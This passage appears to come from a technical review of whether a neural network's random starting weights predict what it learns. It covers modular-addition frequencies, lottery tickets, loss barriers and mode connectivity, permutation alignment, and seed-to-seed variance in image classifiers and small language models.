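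Take a neuron with three frequencies whose input and output magnitudes all start at the same value. Their misalignments start at 30°, 60° and 120°. Solving the equations gives these output magnitudes, as multiples of the starting value:

| Starting misalignment | When the leader has doubled | When it has grown 10-fold | When it has grown 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 2.0 | 10 | 100 |
| 60° | 1.8 | 5.6 | 11 |
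| 120° | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

The frequency whose misalignment starts at 120° first shrinks by about 3 percent, until its misalignment falls below 90°. The leading frequency grows from 10 to 100 times its initial size in less than a tenth of the time it took to grow the first tenfold. The equations hold that long only if the weights start out very small.

Starting magnitude also matters. If both magnitudes of a frequency start c times as large, it develops in the same way but c times as fast. The 60° frequency would therefore win if it started more than about 6 percent larger than the 30° frequency, and the 120° frequency would win if it started more than about 42 percent larger. In ordinary random weights, the standard deviation of the magnitudes across frequencies is about half their average, so a large magnitude can easily make up for poor alignment.

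### What He, Wang and colleagues proved and what they observed

The proof covers only frequencies that start with equal magnitudes. Among these, the one with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate, and with high probability it does so quickly. He, Wang and colleagues support the role of magnitude with simulations that start from many combinations of magnitude and misalignment. They also show how one neuron develops from ordinary random weights, but don't report how often the rule is right across all 512 neurons.

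The proof also assumes a squaring activation instead of the ReLU, infinitely small training steps, and training on all 529 possible sums. The main experiments used the ReLU and AdamW. To justify analyzing squaring instead of the ReLU, He, Wang and colleagues replaced the ReLU in a trained network with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent with the absolute value, the square or the fourth power, and fell to about 4 percent, roughly chance, with x or x³. So the trained network relies on the even part of the ReLU, which gives the same output for x and −x, as squaring does.

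The two functions behave less alike during training. Networks that square their neurons' summed inputs often train unstably, because a few well-aligned neurons outgrow the rest. In ReLU networks, the frequencies are not fully separate, because a neuron that starts with a pure wave of frequency k also acquires small waves at multiples of k. The push toward the r-th multiple is only about 1/r² as strong.

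Training on every possible sum leaves no unseen sums for testing. In another experiment, He, Wang and colleagues trained on 75 percent of the sums with strong weight decay. The network first memorized its training examples and solved the remaining sums only much later, a delay that researchers call grokking. One frequency in each neuron was already becoming dominant during memorization, and weight decay then removed most of what remained of the other frequencies.

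### Why the draw hardly affects the answers

The rule describes single neurons, but the network as a whole depends much less on the random starting weights. If each neuron is equally likely to end up with any of the 11 frequencies, about 47 of the 512 neurons will have each one, and the chance that at least one frequency is missing is below 10⁻²⁰. He, Wang and colleagues found all 11, with the phases for each frequency spread evenly around the circle.

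Even spreading cancels the parts of the scores that depend on individual phases. With squaring, the score of answer j is then proportional to

−1 + 11.5 · [j = x + y] + 5.75 · [j = 2x] + 5.75 · [j = 2y],

where each bracket is 1 if its equation holds modulo 23 and 0 otherwise. For 3 + 9, the right answer 12 scores 10.5, the wrong answers 6 and 18 score 4.75, and all the others score −1. A different draw would give the neurons different frequencies but leave these scores about the same.

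We can use the starting weights to predict individual neurons inside this network after training, but they add almost nothing to a prediction of its outputs. Theory predicts this pattern for wide networks whose features change during training.

The random starting weights have more influence when only a few frequencies survive training. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, studied networks with a trainable embedding followed by two hidden layers. With strong weight decay, only three to five frequencies remained in the embedding after training. They drew ten starting embeddings and trained each 50 times, with new random weights in the other layers and newly randomized data. The stronger a frequency was in the starting embedding, the more often it survived (correlation 0.85). When they changed a frequency's starting strength directly, the frequency almost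 always survived if its strength was far above average and rarely survived if it was far below.

These are only odds, because the same embedding led to different survivors in different runs. Ding and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict survival from a frequency's starting strength and its growth at the fourth training step. It was right 83.8 percent of the time, but that is no evidence of a useful forecast unless its data held similar numbers of survivors and non-survivors. The team used numbers modulo 59, which have 29 frequencies. If three to five survive, predicting that every frequency dies is right 83 to 90 percent of the time.

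### When networks learn different algorithms

Networks that add correctly can also differ in how they do it. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59 and identified two algorithms. Both place the numbers around a circle, like hours on a clock face.

The "Clock" algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers, which requires multiplying their coordinates. The "Pizza" algorithm finds the midpoint between the two numbers and computes the answer from its direction, which requires only absolute values that ReLU neurons can easily compute. But the midpoint of two opposite numbers is the center of the circle, which has no direction. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 both give the center, although the answers are 8 and 10.

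The scores for a possible answer c show which algorithm a network uses. If ω is the angle between neighboring numbers' positions, one circle contributes

Clock: cos(ω(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| · cos(ω(a + b − c)).

The extra factor in the Pizza score is zero when a and b are opposite each other on a circle. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8 percent, compared with 91.4 percent when they kept three. The network that He, Wang and colleagues studied has a similar weakness, which produces the false peaks at 2x and 2y.

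Architecture largely determines which of the two algorithms a network learns. Zhong and colleagues mixed ordinary attention with constant attention, which treats all tokens alike, in proportions from 0 to 100 percent. One-layer models mostly learned Pizza when the share of ordinary attention was low and Clock when it was high. In wider models, the change from Pizza to Clock occurred at a larger share of ordinary attention. We can therefore predict the algorithm fairly well from the initialization statistics, which include the architecture.

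Zhong and colleagues report that the starting weights can also change which algorithm a network learns. However, each run in their main experiments had its own randomly chosen mixture of attention, so the results don't show how often two sets of starting weights lead to different algorithms under identical settings. Many of the trained networks used neither algorithm in a clean form. A strict test for circular embeddings was passed by 34 percent of the one-layer models and 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not analyze in detail.

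Whether Clock and Pizza count as different algorithms depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions. For example, a neuron of frequency 15 in a Pizza network responds strongly to about every fourth number, because 59/15 is 3.93, so it gives a rough remainder after division by four. Neurons of other frequencies give other remainders. If so, the general method can be predicted from the task, though the details vary.

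Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, reached a similar conclusion on a broader set of tasks. They trained networks to combine elements of mathematical groups, such as the 120 ways to reorder five objects. Given two reorderings, the network must output the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one after the other. A group's elements can be written as matrices that multiply in the same way as the elements combine. The several basic ways to do this are called irreducible representations, and for modular addition they correspond to the frequencies.

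All the networks that Chughtai and colleagues analyzed turned the two elements into matrices, multiplied them, and compared the product with each possible answer. But which representations a network learned, how many, and in what order varied with the seed and the training settings. In the main example, the network learned one representation after about 250 passes through the data and another after about 50,000. They did not find a rule for predicting these differences from the starting weights.

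### Finding logical clauses in the starting weights

In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) looked for early versions of features in a different task. Their networks receive a list of yes/no inputs and must detect whether at least one of several clauses is true. Each clause is a set of four inputs, and it is true when all four are "yes".

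The inputs first pass through a layer that mixes them, so the hidden layer's weights show no obvious pattern. Multiplying the two layers' weight matrices gives the effective weight of each original input on each neuron. Each pairing of a neuron with a clause, which Bebchuk and Shavit call a location, has four effective weights, one for each input in the clause.

Training tends to produce two patterns of signs, called codes. If a neuron's output counts as evidence for "yes", all four effective weights become positive, so the neuron responds most when the whole clause is true. If its output counts as evidence against it, one weight becomes positive and three become negative.

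The distance from a code is the number of weights that have the wrong sign or are too close to zero. Suppose the four weights start at 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.4, and all are large enough to count. In a "yes" neuron, only the third has the wrong sign, so the distance is 1. In a neuron that gives evidence against, at least two signs have to change, so the distance is 2. Bebchuk and Shavit count a location as near if its distance is 0 or 1. Many random locations are near. Ignoring the size requirement, 5 of the 16 possible sign patterns are near for a "yes" neuron, and 11 are near for a neuron that gives evidence against.

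They compared networks with 32 hidden neurons, averaging over five seeds and three kinds of mixing layer. The masks kept half of the hidden layer's weights. To find winning tickets, they trained a whole network and kept the weights they estimated would do the most damage if removed.

| Network | All locations near at the start | Eventual codes near at the start | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
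| Whole network | 38.9% | 59.4% | 77.1% |
| Random mask | 37.0% | 54.6% | 73.6% |
| Ticket, original starting weights | 37.1% | 69.3% | 76.7% |
| Ticket, rewound to epoch 10 | 39.4% | 78.9% | 76.9% |

More of the tickets' near locations were where codes later formed, although the tickets did not start with many more near locations than the random masks. Based on these averages, a near location was about 3.8 times as likely as a distant one to become a code in a ticket with its original weights, and about twice as likely with a random mask.

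The ticket masks depend on training, so the whole network is the fairest test of prediction from initialization. In the whole network, locations that were near at the start were about 2.3 times as likely as distant ones to become codes, but about 40 percent of the final codes came from locations that were not near at the start.

A mask also changes the distances. Each effective weight is a sum over many hidden-layer weights, so removing some of them can flip its sign. In one run, Bebchuk and Shavit kept only 25 percent of the hidden layer's starting weights, using a mask from the trained network. This created many new codes, and the sparse network was 85.6 percent accurate before it was trained. Training it raised the accuracy to 96.3 percent. This mask resembles the supermasks found in image classifiers.

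### Crowded neurons lose some of their codes

Many near locations never become codes, and Bebchuk and Shavit found that this was more likely when the same neuron had more near locations for other clauses. A "yes" neuron that responds to two clauses receives the same total input from one complete clause as from two half-complete ones, although only the complete clause should count. Each additional clause creates more of these confusions.

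Training sometimes moves a code to another neuron instead of losing it. In one sparse network, a neuron started with codes for four clauses. After training it had three, and another neuron had acquired the fourth. Networks with ticket masks reproduced about 53 percent of the whole network's codes on the same neurons, compared with 20 percent for random masks. The match was closer when Bebchuk and Shavit counted a code that appeared on any neuron. Predicting whether a particular neuron will have a code after training therefore requires considering what else that neuron could represent and which other neurons could take over the code.

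Bebchuk and Shavit also used distance to choose masks before training or during its first 20 epochs. In most comparisons, these masks led to higher accuracy and more codes than masks from SNIP, GraSP, SynFlow or weight size, although the accuracy advantage over weight size was narrow. The choice mattered less in larger networks, with 128 to 256 hidden neurons, where all the methods came close to perfect accuracy.

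### Why these forecasts don't yet work for large models

Both methods require a list of the possible features before training starts. For modular addition, the 11 frequencies are known from the mathematics. For the logic task, measuring the distances requires knowing which inputs belong to each clause, which is what the network has to learn. Nobody has such a list for a language model. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler features, can suggest one, but researchers normally apply them to trained models.

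The growth equations also describe an unusually simple situation, in which a single hidden layer receives fixed inputs and its neurons barely interact. In a deep network, a neuron's inputs change as earlier layers learn, so a starting weight that suits the early inputs may not suit later ones. Even in Ding and colleagues' networks, which had only an embedding and two hidden layers, a frequency's starting strength predicted only how likely it was to survive. Bebchuk and Shavit are similarly cautious about their own result, which they compare to a cancer treatment that works in mice.

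Correctly forecasting features might still not answer the questions people have about large models. The frequencies in modular addition are interchangeable, so a wide network solves the task whichever neurons learn them. A forecast would have to identify features that no others can replace to explain why some language-model runs acquire a capability that others lack.

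## Nudging the starting weights and joining the trained networks

We can test how much the outcome of training depends on a network's exact starting weights without a list of the features it might learn. Researchers change the starting weights slightly, train both versions in the same way and compare the results. One way to compare them is to measure the loss along the straight line between the two sets of trained weights. If the loss stays low all along the line, the networks lie in the same basin, a connected region of low loss.

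### How to measure a loss barrier

Let A and B stand for the weights of two trained networks and L for the loss. The weights a fraction α of the way from A to B are (1 − α)A + αB, and the loss barrier is

max over α of [ L((1 − α)A + αB) − (1 − α)L(A) − αL(B) ],

where α runs from 0 to 1. The subtracted terms are the loss we would see if it changed evenly from one end of the line to the other. Two networks with a barrier near zero have linear mode connectivity. Some studies subtract the plain average of the two losses, which makes no difference when they are equal, and some use the share of wrong answers instead of the loss.

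Suppose a network has one weight, w, and multiplies its input by w². If the correct output equals the input, the loss for an input of 1 is L(w) = (w² − 1)².

| w | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.56 | 0 |

The loss is zero at w = −1 and w = 1, with a barrier of height 1 between them. With small steps, gradient descent takes any positive starting weight to 1 and any negative one to −1. Changing the starting weight from 0.01 to −0.01 therefore changes the endpoint, but a nudge of the same size after w has reached 0.5 does not.

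The two endpoints compute the same function, however, because w² is 1 at both. Two networks separated by a barrier are in different basins but may still behave identically. For real networks, we need to know how easily a nudge changes the basin and whether the basins differ in more than how the weights are arranged.

### Copies trained on different data orders

Frankle and colleagues ran the original experiment in their 2019 paper on linear mode connectivity. They trained an image classifier for some number of steps, copied it, and finished training the two copies with different data orders and different random alterations of the images. They measured the barrier in error rates and treated barriers below 2 percentage points as zero.

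Copies made at initialization passed this test only in the smallest network, which classified handwritten digits. In all the larger networks, error on the line between the copies rose to the level of random guessing, so sharing every starting weight was not enough to bring two runs to the same basin.

Copies made a little later did reach the same basin:

| Network | Dataset | Share of training completed before copying |
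|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

Copies made later also have less training left in which to drift apart. To check whether this explained the result, Frankle and colleagues gave the copies of the two CIFAR-10 networks a full-length training run no matter when the copies were made, and the barriers were the same.

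The copies in this experiment received different data at every step, so the experiment doesn't show how small a difference can send two runs to different basins.

### Changing a single weight

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed every difference except one. They made training deterministic and then did the following:

1. Train a network up to a chosen step.
2. Copy it and add a small perturbation to the weights of one copy.
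3. Finish training both copies on the same batches, with the same image alterations.
4. Measure the barrier between them.

The perturbation was either an extra training step on a separate batch or random noise with the same distribution as He initialization. Both kinds were rescaled to a chosen size, expressed relative to the size of the network's starting weights.

In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, a perturbation of 0.01 percent at initialization reliably led to a large barrier between the trained networks, and changing a single weight was also enough. Jordan had found that a tiny change to one weight altered as many individual answers as a new seed did. Kwok and colleagues' result shows that such a change can also move the network to a different basin.

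This sensitivity faded quickly. When Kwok and colleagues applied the same perturbations 0.5 percent of the way through training, the barriers were much smaller. At that point, step 125 of 25,000, the network had seen only about a third of the training images and the learning rate was still rising to its full value. Halfway through training, only perturbations of about 10 percent produced any barrier.

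At initialization, both kinds of perturbation caused large barriers, so the instability does not depend on pushing the weights in a special direction. Direction mattered more later in training. Neither the distance between the two copies' weights nor the barrier grew exponentially, whereas small differences in textbook chaos do. Kwok and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

Reordering one copy's neurons to match the other's did not lower the barrier, which suggests that the nudge does more than change which neuron takes on which role. The matching method is approximate, so a better order could exist, but the same method does somewhat lower barriers between networks with separate initial draws.

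Other measurements suggest that the copies learned different things. Copies with larger barriers between them had less similar internal activity, by a measure that ignores the order of the neurons. Averaging two copies' outputs improved accuracy more when their activity was less similar, and averaging would not improve accuracy if the copies gave the same answers.

A rule that predicts the basin from the starting weights would have to be sensitive to changes in single weights, as would a rule that predicts individual answers. A rule that used the weights from step 125 would need less precision, but by then the network has started learning from data.

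### What makes training more stable

Kwok and colleagues found that the outcome was more stable when they warmed up the learning rate over 20 percent of training instead of 2 percent, used batches four times as large, or replaced the 20-layer network with a wider 8-layer one. Adam and weight decay made it less stable. Combining the wider network with the slower warm-up improved stability more than either change alone, but perturbing that network at initialization still produced a barrier.

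In theory, width may help because it brings networks closer to the lazy regime, where the output is a linear function of the weights. Averaging the weights of two copies then averages their outputs. With squared loss, the loss of the averaged output can't exceed the average of the two losses, so the barrier is zero. Kwok and colleagues suspect that their wide, shallow network was closer to this regime.

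Networks that start from pretrained weights are usually much more stable. Kwok and colleagues pretrained ResNet-50s on one image dataset and fine-tuned them on another. Perturbations during fine-tuning had less effect than perturbations in networks trained from random weights, and longer pretraining increased the stability further.

Language models did not follow this pattern consistently. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT model from checkpoints saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of the five tasks, the last checkpoint led to the largest barriers. In one of these tasks, deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, the model reached 91 percent accuracy when fine-tuned from the last checkpoint and 84 percent from the earliest. Longer pretraining could also reduce stability in OLMo, a larger language model that they fine-tuned on math problems.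 They speculate that the models had fitted the pretraining data too closely and become brittle, but did not test this.

### Reordering neurons before averaging

Two networks with separate initial draws usually have a large barrier between them, but this may only mean that their neurons are in a different order. Here are two networks that both compute ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂):

| | Neuron 1: input weights | Neuron 1: output weight | Neuron 2: input weights | Neuron 2: output weight |
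|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | −1 |
| Network B | 0, 1 | −1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |

The averaged network outputs zero for every input. If we swap B's neurons before averaging, which doesn't change B's function, B becomes identical to A, and so does the average.

In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that neuron order accounts for nearly all barriers in wide networks. *REPAIR* (2022) states the conjecture formally for networks that are wide enough and weights that SGD finds. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes a weak version, in which the right order for a network may depend on which other network it is joined to, from a strong version, in which each network has one order that works with all the others. Experiments that align networks only in pairs can't establish the strong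 version.

Trying every order is impossible, since a ResNet-50 has about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ of them. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, found a fast approximation called weight matching. For each layer in turn, it finds the order that makes the layer's weights most similar to the other network's, and it cycles through the layers until the orders stop changing. This takes seconds to a few minutes and uses no data. They used it to remove the barrier between two separately trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, which nobody had done before.

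Kiss, Muntag and colleagues note in *BUMP* (2026) that this success required networks 16 to 32 times as wide as the standard design. In their own ResNet-20s, large barriers remained after weight matching at both the standard width and twice that width. Ainsworth and colleagues could reduce the barrier on ImageNet but not remove it. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) also reports that reordering removed barriers in wide networks but not in narrow ones, and takes this as a sign that narrow networks find different solutions.

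Averaging can also create part of a barrier by reducing the variance of neurons' activity. Suppose the activity of two matched neurons has variance 1 in each network and a correlation of 0.5. Their average has variance (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. If the variance shrank by the same factor in each of ten layers, only about 6 percent of it would remain. *REPAIR* describes this collapse and corrects it by rescaling the averaged network's activity to match the originals. According to Kiss and colleagues, this correction extended the Git Re-Basin results to networks with batch normalization and networks with no normalization.

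Reordered networks seem to hold useful information about each other. Kiss and colleagues moved the weights of ResNet-20s, each 16 times the standard width, 10 percent of the way toward a reordered partner. This raised test accuracy by 0.18 points on average. Moving toward the same partner without reordering it, or in a random direction, gave no gain.

Most of what makes networks easy to align comes from training. Ainsworth and colleagues found that weight matching worked poorly on fully connected networks at initialization and improved gradually during training. They also constructed a set of good weights that no reordering can join to another solution without a barrier, so the architecture alone does not guarantee a single basin. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* describes how to put untrained networks in the same loss valley by reordering their neurons,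 but the method chooses the order using the training data, so the order contains information about the task, much as a supermask does.

### Aligning transformers

Reordering neurons is usually not enough for transformers, because many other changes to their weights also leave the function unchanged. An attention score is a product of a "query" from one token and a "key" from another, so doubling all the query weights and halving all the key weights has no effect. More generally, we can multiply the queries by any invertible matrix if we undo it in the keys. We can also rotate the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, as long as we rotate the weights of every layer to match.

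Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, used this wider set of symmetries to align separately trained models. They started with weight matching, then adjusted the alignment by gradient descent to lower the loss on the line between the models. This method produced the first straight paths with little or no barrier between vision transformers and between GPT-2 language models.

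*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) extended the approach to larger models by adjusting both endpoints instead of one. The language-model barriers below were measured on Wikipedia text, and the vision transformer's on ImageNet.

| Model | Barrier before alignment | After weight matching | After Li and Shen's method |
|---|---|---|---|
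| Vision transformer, large | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.66 |
| Pythia, 160 million weights | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3.74 | not reported | 0.18 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 8.10 | not reported | 1.53 |

For language models, we can convert the loss to perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model chooses among. A barrier of 0.18 raises perplexity by about 20 percent, while OLMo's barrier of 1.53 multiplies it by 4.6.

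These low barriers are weaker evidence of similarity than they seem, because alignment can adapt the models between the two originals to the text used for aligning, which was also Wikipedia text. It can't change what the originals compute. The two largest Pythia models had perplexities of 13.2 and 13.0. Perplexity fell to 9.7 a tenth of the way along the line between them, probably because of this adaptation, and was 15.7 in the middle. The loss rises by 0.48 when measured from the point a tenth of the way along, rather than 0.18.

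The middle models also did worse in ways that the Wikipedia loss did not capture. For Pythia with 1 billion weights, accuracy fell from 83.9 to 64.4 percent on one set of science questions and from 56.7 to 37.2 percent on another. Li and Shen acknowledge this limitation and suggest that aligning the models on more data might help.

Two networks with a loss barrier on the straight line between them may still be joined by a curved path of low loss. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports such paths between GPT-2 models, including pairs in which one was trained with AdamW and the other with Muon. The two optimizers left recognizably different weights, with AdamW's matrices stretching a few directions far more than the rest and Muon's being more even. We can therefore predict this property from the training recipe without knowing the particular starting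 weights. The paper also includes a small two-layer example in which the two optimizers reach perfect solutions, but the loss rises along every path between them.

### When width alone removes the barrier

Very wide networks may not need any alignment before averaging. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, trained pairs of image classifiers from different seeds and averaged their weights directly. The averaged network was only 2.7 percentage points less accurate than the originals for ResNet-20s at 32 times the standard width, and 1.3 points less accurate for VGG-11s at 16 times the standard width. Randomly shuffling one network's neurons before averaging did little harm.

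The explanation differs from the one for reordering. In these wide networks, only a small share of the neurons in a layer are strongly active, and two networks mostly use different ones. Suppose network A computes ReLU(x) with neuron 1, whose input and output weights are both 1, while neuron 2's weights are zero. Network B swaps the two neurons' roles. In the averaged network, both neurons have input and output weights of 0.5. Each contributes 0.25 · ReLU(x), so the output is 0.5 · ReLU(x), a quarter of the sum of A's and B's outputs.

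The averaged network therefore contains both originals and acts like an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several networks. Its scores are too small, but the same category still scores highest. When Ito and colleagues multiplied the scores by a constant to correct their size, the loss barrier also came close to zero.

The effect required strong weight decay. With a weight decay of 0.003, many of the networks' neurons were nearly unused and the barriers were small, but with 0.0001 the barriers in the ResNets and VGGs were large. The experiments also covered only fairly simple image datasets. Even so, they show that a low barrier doesn't require two networks to have learned matching features. In this example, the average would have combined A and B in the same way even if they had computed different functions.

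### Does a forecast need to identify the basin?

Kwok and colleagues' results seem to conflict with the work on alignment. They changed one starting weight and could not remove the barrier between the trained copies by reordering neurons, whereas Ainsworth and colleagues did so for networks with entirely different starting weights. Much of the difference probably comes from width. Ainsworth and colleagues' barrier-free ResNets were many times wider than usual, while Kwok and colleagues used networks of a more ordinary width, at which reordering also leaves large barriers between networks with separately drawn starting weights.

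If all the basins contain the same function up to symmetry, we can forecast a network's behavior without knowing which basin it will reach. In the single-weight example, the output is right whether w ends at 1 or −1. Theory suggests that very wide networks may come close to this.

If the basins contain different functions, knowing which one a network will end up in would improve predictions of its behavior. Kwok and colleagues' measurements suggest that the functions do differ between basins at ordinary width, but at that width the basin also depends on tiny details of the starting weights and on the data order. So the starting weights seem hardest to use for prediction in the networks where they most affect behavior.

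### Networks without a barrier can still behave differently

A loss barrier measures performance only on the examples used to compute the loss. Suppose a model outputs a·x₁ + b·x₂, the right output is x₁, and x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the training data. The model with a = 1 and b = 0 makes no errors on this data, and neither does the model with a = 0 and b = 1. Every model on the line between them also has a + b = 1 and makes no errors, so the barrier is zero. But on a new input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first model outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

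The evidence linking basins to behavior is mostly about models in different basins. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, argue that two models without linear connectivity use different mechanisms, meaning that different changes to the input leave their answers unaffected. This claim can hold only after we account for symmetries, since w = 1 and w = −1 compute the same function despite the barrier between them. The claim also doesn't imply that connected models share a mechanism. Lubana and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning can leave a model relying on a misleading cue it learned earlier.

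Basins can still be informative. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied BERT models fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All the models started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the seed, which set the data order and the starting weights of the final layer.

The models performed similarly on familiar examples but differently on sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. "The dog scared the cat" does not imply "The dog was scared by the cat", but a model that only checks for shared words will predict that it does. Juneja and colleagues compared the five models that relied least on this shortcut with the five that relied on it most. There was little or no barrier between models in the same group, but there were clear barriers between models from different groups.

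They sorted all the models into basins using the largest barrier on any part of the line between two models. This measure detects bumps that the ordinary barrier misses. If the loss along a line goes 1, 0, 0.8, 0, 1, the ordinary barrier is zero because the loss never rises above the endpoints, but the barrier between the two low points is 0.8. A model's basin predicted how well it avoided the word-overlap shortcut, and was a much better predictor than a measure of how sharply the loss rises around the model. A similar split appeared in models that judged whether two questions meant the same thing.

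A model's basin only partly predicted its behavior. Models in the basin with less reliance on the word-overlap shortcut were more likely to use a shortcut based on grammatical structure. The basins poorly predicted the use of a third shortcut, based on unbroken runs of shared words. Behavior also varied within a basin. On the line between the weights of two models that relied on word overlap, the loss on the trick sentences was much lower than at either end.

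Juneja and colleagues also followed the question-matching models during fine-tuning. Some models near the edge of the shortcut-prone group later moved toward the other group, while models near the center of either group became more firmly part of it. The researchers suggest that connections between partly trained models could be used to predict early which strategy a run will end up with. This forecast would use weights already partly trained on the task and would need other runs for comparison.

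## Training the same model many times with different seeds

Training a network many times with different seeds and comparing the results is the most direct way to measure how much the trained network depends on chance. The seed has almost no effect on the average accuracy of a standard image classifier, but it can strongly affect accuracy on unusual inputs, or whether a small language model learns a particular skill. Most of these experiments change the starting weights and the data order together, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from the starting weights.

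### Lucky seeds and the test set

In *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), 10,000 short training runs on CIFAR-10 with different seeds ended with accuracies between 89.01 and 90.83 percent, a gap that can be enough to get a new method published.

Jordan tested whether high-scoring networks are better in general or just happen to suit one set of test images. If some seeds produce better networks, the networks that do best on half of the test images should also do better than average on the other half. After full training, the top quarter of networks on one half were only 0.02 percentage points above average on the other. The best network on one half was no better than average on the other.

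The reason is that the networks' mistakes on different images are nearly independent. For example, 36.2 percent of the 60,000 networks got one particular image right, and 60.7 percent got another right. If the two were independent, 22.0 percent of networks would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.8 percent. With independent mistakes on n images, the variance of accuracy is

(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ),

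where εᵢ is the share of runs that get image i wrong. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 test images are coin flips and every network gets the rest right. The average accuracy is then 95 percent, and the number of mistakes has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.25), or about 16 images, which is 0.16 percentage points. When Jordan put the measured error rates into the formula, it gave 0.145 points, and the actual standard deviation was 0.149.

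Jordan then estimated that the networks' accuracies would have a standard deviation of only 0.033 percentage points on an unlimited supply of similar images. Even perfect predictions of these accuracies would therefore barely distinguish the runs.

For tasks with two classes, Jordan could also predict the spread of test scores without comparing runs. The variance is roughly the average error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test examples. This holds if the runs are well calibrated as a group, meaning that if 30 percent of runs label an image "cat", the chance that it shows a cat is about 30 percent. The formula closely matched the spread on 511 two-class versions of CIFAR-10. The average error rate depends on the training recipe, and the formula can be applied without knowing any run's starting weights.

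### When the differences are real

Networks trained only briefly do differ in true accuracy. When networks were trained for four passes through the data instead of 64, their test scores had a standard deviation of 0.56 points, and Jordan estimated that their true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.52. The runs in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* were also short, so some of their spread may have come from differences in true accuracy.

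Unstable fine-tuning can also make true accuracy vary between runs. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one.

Differences also grow when the test data is unlike the training data. Across 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs, true accuracy varied by 0.034 points on similar photographs and 0.257 points on sketches. Jordan had no explanation for this.

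Language researchers had already found larger differences of this kind. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) cites two influential examples. In 2019, McCoy, Min and Linzen reported that BERT models with similar test scores varied widely in how they handled unfamiliar sentences. D'Amour and colleagues then documented differences on a range of stress tests and called the problem underspecification, because the training data and recipe don't determine how a model will behave on such inputs. The BERT models that Juneja and colleagues sorted into basins are a later example, since they relied on word overlap to different degrees.

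### Fifty runs of a small language model

Repeated runs are rarer for language models because each one costs more. Much of the research uses *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), a public collection of training runs. It adds nine runs to the original one for each of five sizes of Pythia, an existing family of language models. The five sizes range from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each run lasted 143,000 steps and covered about 300 billion tokens of mostly English text. The collection includes 154 checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from every run, beginning with the untrained network.

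Average scores on multiple-choice questions were generally consistent across seeds, but individual answers varied more. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. At the end of training, kappa between runs was about 0.5. If chance agreement on four-option questions is 25 percent, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs gave the same answer to about 62 percent of them. These weak models have to guess on many questions, so some of the disagreement probably comes from guessing.

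Only two of the 50 runs were clear outliers, both of them training models with 410 million weights. Their loss jumped during training, and they finished with unusually low scores.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that these models give to every possible next token. They used five runs of each size and 4,662 positions in held-out text. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

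KL(p, q) = Σ p(s) ln( p(s)/q(s) ),

where p and q are the two models' probabilities and the sum runs over all tokens s. It is zero when the models agree exactly. If one model gives "cat" and "dog" 50 percent each and the other gives them 90 and 10 percent, the divergence is 0.51.

The divergence between seeds went through four phases:

| Training steps | What the models are learning | Divergence between seeds |
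|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Almost nothing; all tokens are about equally likely | Nearly constant |
| 16 to 256 | How common each token is | Falls sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | How to use the preceding text | Rises sharply |
| After 2,000 | How to make better use of longer contexts | Falls slowly in larger models, hardly at all in the smallest |

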